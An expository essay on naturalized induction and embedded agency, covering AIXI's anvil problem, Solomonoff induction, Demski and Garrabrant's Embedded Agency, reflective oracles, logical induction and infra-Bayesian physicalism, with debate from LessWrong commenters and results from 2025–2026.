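People also observe only their own survival, yet they know that they are mortal, largely because they see others die and take themselves to be the same kind of thing. Bensinger says that he thinks of himself as "one mind among many" and that AIXI can't. Quine's psychologist reasons as Bensinger does, since he takes his own position in the world to be just like his subject's. AIXI could watch a thousand other robots being crushed and learn the physics perfectly, but it would still need a rule linking the physics to its own data, on which the data stop when this particular machine breaks. That rule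 is a bridge hypothesis, and past data can't settle it, because AIXI's data have never stopped. AIXI's expectation therefore depends on its prior. It isn't obvious that "the data stop" always takes more bits to specify than some continuation, so Bensinger has shown that AIXI has no good reason to expect death, but not that it must expect to live.

Other readers thought the anvil had little to do with Cartesian boundaries. One described it as the familiar problem of learning by trial and error when some errors are irreversible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, often assume this problem doesn't arise, and the reader doubted that it could be solved in general without prior knowledge or supervision. A parent commented under *The Problem with AIXI* that small children would make this kind of mistake if nobody stopped them. This objection is right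 about the anvil, since no learner can learn from a fatal mistake. It doesn't cover the mushroom, where the agent survives with altered reasoning and AIXI's formula still predicts that it will choose as well as before.

According to a commenter who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, Hutter thought it won't matter in practice. On this view, an agent with a camera sees its own arm move when it acts, as a person sees their own hand writing, and will build a model of its hardware from that. The commenter allowed a possible exception for the hardware that produces and stores the actions. This exception is large, because an anvil has to hit that hardware for the problem to arise.

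Supporters of updateless decision theory thought they already had the answer. One reader explained that an updateless agent would see that much less depends on its future outputs in a universe where it has dropped the anvil, and would normally count this as a loss, without needing to imagine what it would experience afterwards. Bensinger replied that this would be very good news, but that he and several others didn't understand the theory well enough to tell whether it solved the problem or restated it. He asked for concrete cases in which the updateless agent does better than AIXI, and said that merging two open problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or brings some insight. His caution was reasonable, since the agent has to recognize its own algorithm inside a physical world and nobody had a general method for that.

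### The problem of naturalized induction

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, made the issue part of MIRI's research agenda. They defined naturalized induction as the problem of formally stating the induction problem faced by "an intelligent agent embedded within and computed by its environment". They wanted a definition of good performance and did not expect it to yield a practical algorithm directly.

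MIRI's researchers use chess to show why a definition matters. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that player, but its description makes clear what practical chess programs are approximating.

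For prediction from outside the world, Solomonoff had already supplied such a definition. Soares restates it as a score that any predictor *A* can receive. Let *M*ₜ be the bit that environment *M* prints on turn *t*, and *A*ₜ the probability that *A* gave to a 1. Then

S_M(*A*) = Σₜ [*M*ₜ log *A*ₜ + (1 − *M*ₜ) log(1 − *A*ₜ)]

SI(*A*) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨*M*⟩) · S_M(*A*).

The first line scores *A* in one environment. A predictor that gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.11 on that turn if the 1 appears and −2.30 if it doesn't, and a perfect predictor scores 0. The second line adds up the scores over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Solomonoff had to answer three questions to write these lines, and Soares argues that Solomonoff's answers fail once the agent is inside the environment.

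| Question | Solomonoff's answer | Difficulty for an agent inside the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which environments count? | Every program that prints bits | Almost none of them contain the agent, and nobody has defined what it means for a program to contain one |
| How is the agent scored? | By its predictions of the next bit | The agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and the surroundings can change the agent |
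| What prior applies? | Shorter programs get more weight | A simplicity measure needs a defined set of possible worlds to apply to |

The first question is also hard because the set of environments has to include the real world, and current physics may be wrong about what kind of thing the world is. Physicists once thought the world was Newtonian. Soares wants a definition that would still work if the universe turned out not to be computable, but he doesn't offer one.

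### An inductor that rules out its own world

Soares argues that using a smaller inductor, one that a computer could run, does not help much. Suppose an inductor considers only programs shorter than 10 bits and runs each for at most 1,000 steps per turn. There are up to 1,023 such programs, so the inductor needs about a million steps per turn. Any world that contains the inductor must perform at least that many steps per turn, since the inductor's computation is part of that world. But the inductor has excluded every world that takes more than 1,000 steps per turn, so it gives zero probability to every world in which it could exist.

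Raising the limit doesn't help, because an inductor that considers worlds that take a million steps needs about a billion steps itself. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only by being larger than every environment it considers, which is impossible for something inside one. An embedded reasoner therefore has to form beliefs about programs it can't run, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty.

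A small inductor could still predict well with a rough model of its surroundings, as people do, but it would lose the guarantee of Solomonoff's theorem, which assumes that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even an arbitrarily small average gap between a predictor and the ideal one can allow a total error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

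Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI doesn't include itself in its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. If its world might contain a second AIXI, the true environment may not be among its hypotheses.

An obvious repair is to stop treating actions specially and let the same programs explain both what the agent sees and what it does. Wyeth and Hutter tested this version, which they call joint AIXI, and found that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They considered the simplest possible environment, in which the reward always copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes confident of this rule. This failure is limited, because those sequences are uncomputable and joint AIXI might never choose them. A standard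 adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment. It is still unknown whether joint AIXI behaves sensibly in ordinary environments.

### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a small game to show that acting from inside the world raises difficulties of its own. An agent faced with a box of ten prizes can take one, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes an extremely long computation. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Computation produces heat, so the agent may destroy the prizes by trying to crack the box.

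Hutter's framework can't express this game. Its environments respond only to an agent's actions, so two agents that act identically must receive identical rewards, even if one runs much hotter. Whether a clever agent could crack the box while staying cool depends on its hardware, which the framework leaves out.

Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, announced the report there in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015). A commenter, benjyhirsch, asked why heat couldn't be one more observation, since a computer with a sensor for its own temperature could learn which actions are followed by heat. Soares agreed that an agent with a high score in Hutter's framework might then win the game, but said nobody should expect it to, because the score doesn't measure that ability. He thought a computable version of AIXI would almost certainly lose, since it has no way to consider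 computing less for a few turns. In his view the game was only an example, and researchers still lacked a general way to score agents on problems where their physical form matters.

This reply to the objection works because adding a temperature sensor changes only what the agent can see. The agent can then detect that it is hot, but the heat comes from the process of choosing an action, and Hutter's agent can choose only which action to take, not how it makes that choice.

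Another commenter, Pentashagon, proposed dropping the action channel. The agent would be a computation running on a machine in the environment, and its actions would be the physical side effects of running it. So8res liked the idea and compared it to a 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent can be just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. He said the idea still needed a prior over environments and a way to define what would happen if a fixed computation gave a different output. Wyeth and Hutter later judged that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

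## Embedded agency and attempts at a formal theory, 2018–2026

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reorganized the problems on MIRI's research agenda around a contrast between two characters, Alexei and Emmy. The two MIRI researchers based the paper on illustrated posts they had published in late 2018.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter him. AIXI is a precise theory of how someone like Alexei should play.

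Emmy, whom Demski and Garrabrant call an embedded agent, lives inside the world she wants to change. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and since she will make only one, it isn't clear what it means to say that another would have been worse. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can study and improve herself, but she can also damage herself. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand her as well as they think they understand Alexei.

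They split the task into four subproblems, which they regard as closely entangled:

- Decision theory asks how an agent can compare its options when it is part of the world that its choice affects.
- Embedded world-models concern how an agent can represent a world that is larger than the agent and contains it.
- Robust delegation asks how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing its original goals.
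- Subsystem alignment asks how an agent can avoid producing parts of itself that work against it.

Quine's question of how evidence leads to theory belongs with world-models.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Like Solomonoff's theorem, most guarantees about Bayesian learners rely on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses. Emmy can't make this assumption, because her head can't hold a complete model of the world. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a learning problem of this kind, in which being part of the environment limits an agent, whatever its capacity.

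One guarantee survives without realizability. Suppose the learner gives hypothesis *h* a prior probability of π(*h*), and *h* gives the evidence *e* a probability of *h*(*e*). The learner's own probability for the evidence, P(*e*), adds up the contributions of all its hypotheses, so it is at least π(*h*) · *h*(*e*). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ P(*e*) ≤ −log₂ *h*(*e*) + log₂(1/π(*h*)).

The left side is the learner's total loss, a penalty for giving low probabilities to things that happened. If a hypothesis has a prior of 1/1024, the learner's loss can therefore exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, however long the data run. A 10-bit gap would result if the learner gave a probability of one half to each of ten events that the hypothesis predicted with certainty.

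This argument does not require *h* to be true, so Demski and Garrabrant think it is misleading to say that AIXI assumes a computable world. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss compared with those of any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable.

But the guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability a learner's probabilities may never converge or match observed frequencies, and the learner may badly misjudge averages, hidden variables and causes. The known proofs that AIXI chooses good actions also assume realizability.

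Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) uses a coin to show how beliefs can fail to settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The learner starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5^*d*, where *d* is the number of heads minus the number of tails.

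With a fair coin, *d* follows a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often and wanders arbitrarily far in both directions. The learner is 99% sure that the probability of heads is 0.6 when *d* is 12, and 99% sure that it is 0.4 when *d* is −12. It will reach both states infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses, *d* is typically around 100 or −100, and the learner is then almost certain of one of these two false values.

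The surviving guarantee applies here because each hypothesis started with probability one half, so neither can beat the learner by more than 1 bit. But this guarantee is of little use when both hypotheses are bad. A learner that ignored the data and always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would do better by about 270 bits over those 10,000 tosses.

Demski considers the reply that the learner should have included the fair coin. He does so in an imaginary dialogue between a conventional Bayesian and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that rational people can change their minds in ways that Bayes' rule does not describe. The Bayesian proposes a prior that covers every possible bias. Jeffrey then describes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, which defeats that prior too. The Bayesian can add this pattern to the prior, and Demski is not sure who would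 win if they kept going. However, an agent inside the world has a special difficulty, because it may face an opponent who works out what the agent expects and does something else, and the agent can't have a correct hypothesis about that opponent.

*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) gives a related example in which the learner predicts well but still reaches the wrong verdict. The learner compares two hypotheses, "biased towards heads" and "biased towards tails", each of which covers a range of biases. As tosses of a fair coin accumulate, the learner's estimate of the bias approaches one half. But the probability the learner gives to "biased towards heads" is, in the long run, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 10% chance that it is above 0.9.

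### A map that changes the road

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. An embedded agent's beliefs are also part of the world they describe, which causes problems when other agents can predict them. If two people play rock-paper-scissors and each can predict the other better than chance, their predictions can't all be right. So in games, realizability can be contradictory as well as unrealistic.

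Game theorists avoid the contradiction with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability one third. But this assumes the players have correct beliefs about each other from the start. Players who have to learn each other's behaviour need a prior that gives some probability to how the other actually behaves, and finding one is called the grain of truth problem. They can't solve it by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another one, without end.

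In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed an answer called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Normally it can't answer questions about machines that use the oracle, because such a machine could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle can answer them because it sometimes answers at random. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the rule. Suppose a machine always produces an answer, and the oracle is asked whether the machine's probability of printing a 1 is greater than some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly *p*.

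Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine prints a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rule allows a random answer in that case.

With such an oracle, a theory can treat agents like other parts of their environment, as machines that consult the oracle, and the agents can have accurate beliefs about each other. MIRI's researchers used this to construct a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled.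 *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor, proves that agents of this type can learn to play unknown games against each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

These agents still need unlimited computing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

### Not knowing what follows

A reasoner might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still be unable to work out tomorrow's weather. This is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not account for it, because an ideal Bayesian knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

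A commenter under *Embedded World-Models*, one of the 2018 posts, asked whether an agent could just use a rough simulation of itself, as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. Another reader replied that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, and that logical uncertainty is the theory of how to do this.

Bayesian updating doesn't extend easily to such cases. To update on an observation, a learner must know how probable each hypothesis makes it, and it doesn't know this if it hasn't worked out what the hypothesis implies. Demski and Garrabrant add that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A learner that updates on each theorem it proves therefore has no correct hypothesis on its list,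 and its beliefs about unproved statements can swing like those of the learner with the coin.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a partial answer. It adapts an old standard of rationality, under which nobody should be able to sell you a "Dutch book", a set of bets that you are sure to lose. Avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing all the consequences of your beliefs, so logical induction requires protection only against strategies that compute their bets quickly. Demski explains why this is enough to stop endless swings in confidence. If your confidence in a statement keeps falling below 30% and rising above 70%, a bookmaker can buy bets on it from you when your confidence is low and sell them back when it is high. The bookmaker can repeat this forever, so the confidence of a reasoner who meets the standard must eventually settle.

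Demski and Garrabrant call logical induction "an early attempt". A computer could in principle run the algorithm, but it takes far longer to run than the betting strategies it protects against. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it does well by using more computation than its competitors.

### Views from nowhere

*Embedded Agency* describes naturalized induction as the problem of learning models of the world that include the learner. Demski and Garrabrant outline Bensinger's approach, in which a bridge hypothesis connects what the agent knows by introspection to its hypotheses about the universe.

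They aren't sure that this is the right structure, and write that it is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning". They also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose 1986 book *The View from Nowhere* is about how to combine a person's own perspective with an objective picture of the world. They suggest that Nagel would point out that each of the agent's hypotheses describes a world as if seen from outside, which is perhaps a strange way for an agent inside that world to think.

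The doubt is reasonable, since the agent needs a bridge only because its hypotheses leave out its own point of view. But physics also leaves out the agent's point of view, and an agent that ruled out such hypotheses could not learn physics as humans have written it. Demski and Garrabrant don't propose an alternative.

The paper's reference list includes several philosophers, such as Nagel, but not Quine. The closest the paper comes to mentioning him is the word "quining".

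### Locating the agent by its program

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022), had already worked on learning without realizability. In a 2021 AXRP interview, she called embedded agency closely related to that problem. Her approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so that it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent then plans for the worst case in the set. Kosoy and Appel extended this approach to naturalized induction in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). They argue that an agent that needs separate bridge rules takes its own viewpoint too seriously. "All the pixels of the camera go black" is a simple event in the agent's data, so the agent may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of nature change when it happens, even though throwing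 a towel over a camera should not change those laws.

Kosoy and Appel's agent has joint beliefs about physical states and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. The agent locates itself in the world by finding where its own source code runs and on which inputs, much as cousin_it had suggested for updateless decision theory. The agent's beliefs can't be ordinary probabilities, because then almost every program would always count as running. By 2021 Kosoy and Appel had worked out the basic mathematics but had not yet proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one. The theory also puts what they call "odd constraints" on an agent's goals. For instance, the agent can't prefer that a program not run, although many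 people would prefer this if the program simulated someone suffering.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

MIRI shifted its focus to policy and public communication in 2024, and its agent foundations team left that year. The later results come mostly from researchers elsewhere.

Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI can fail in a world where the reward copies the agent's last action. In the same world, joint AIXI's total loss can grow without limit, while ordinary AIXI's stays below a fixed number of bits. The difference arises because joint AIXI also judges hypotheses by how well they predict its own actions, so a hypothesis can gain weight as a theory of the environment by predicting those actions well. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because AIXI's actions don't come from the distribution it uses for prediction, which makes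 it hard to guarantee anything about them.

Kusum proves that a Solomonoff-style predictor with a reflective oracle doesn't have this problem. For example, each even bit of a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything, including a pattern that no program could generate. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. For the reflective predictor, consider the hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and otherwise matches the predictor's forecasts. Machines with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so this hypothesis is already on the predictor's list. It can therefore outperform the predictor by only a limited number of bits, so the predictor has to learn the rule.

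The same argument works for rules that only require the probability of a 1 to lie between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. If *d*ₜ is the distance between the predictor's forecast on turn *t* and the permitted range, then

2 E[Σₜ *d*ₜ²] ≤ (*K*(*l*, *u*) + *C*) ln 2,

where *K*(*l*, *u*) is the length of the shortest program for the two limits and *C* is a constant. The total is finite, so the forecasts approach the permitted range. Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds for every sequence: on the turns when the predictor's forecasts fall in a given range, the frequency of 1s approaches that range, provided there are enough such turns. This recovers some of what a learner loses without realizability. An agent could learn the regular parts of a world whose other parts it can't model, which is close to what Emmy needs, except that the predictor has unlimited computing power.

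*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, describes agents with beliefs about whole universes, themselves included. These agents predict their own actions as well as their inputs, so they can treat what they do as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though both are better off if both cooperate. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Critics of this reasoning object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The team uses reflective oracles to guarantee a grain of truth, and proves that the agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can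 still be wrong about actions the agents never try.

### Capable agents without the theory

Developers have built capable AI agents without solving any of these problems, and most of the agents have a Cartesian design. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model that produces text and a separate program that turns the text into actions, stores memories and decides when to stop. The design succeeds largely because the model has learned from human writing, which records how people get things done. But small changes in the format of the text can change an agent's behaviour or hide what the model can do. The paper nevertheless treats the split as a reasonable design choice with advantages for oversight, not as an error that developers must correct.

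A commenter under *Embedded World-Models* went further and argued that no ideal theory of this type could guide a real agent, because the rule "consider all practical strategies and follow the best ones" is not itself a practical strategy, and any real agent is just one of the strategies to be considered. Saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult all possible players and weight their moves by past success" doesn't explain why the player is good. Another reader answered that chess programs play well by searching only the first few moves of Shannon's full tree and estimating the rest. The first commenter replied that one ideal has many approximations, some good and some bad, and that you can't tell which are which from the ideal.

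Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build very powerful AI systems while relying on concepts of agency that don't fit anything inside the world, and so will have no good grounds for confidence in how those systems will behave. They don't claim that anyone needs their theory to build a capable agent, noting that evolution produced human brains without any such theory, and they don't expect AI systems to fail by being "bad at counterfactuals". They compare themselves to a theorist whose programmer colleague complains that nobody could run the theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model helps people understand something that also matters for programs they can run.

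This answers the point about capable agents well, since that point shows only that people can build such systems without the theory. It answers the commenter less convincingly, because the results so far depend on oracles or impractically long computations, and developers can't use any of them to judge how far to trust a particular system. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the arguments over whether AI developers need these insights are long and that their paper doesn't try to settle them.
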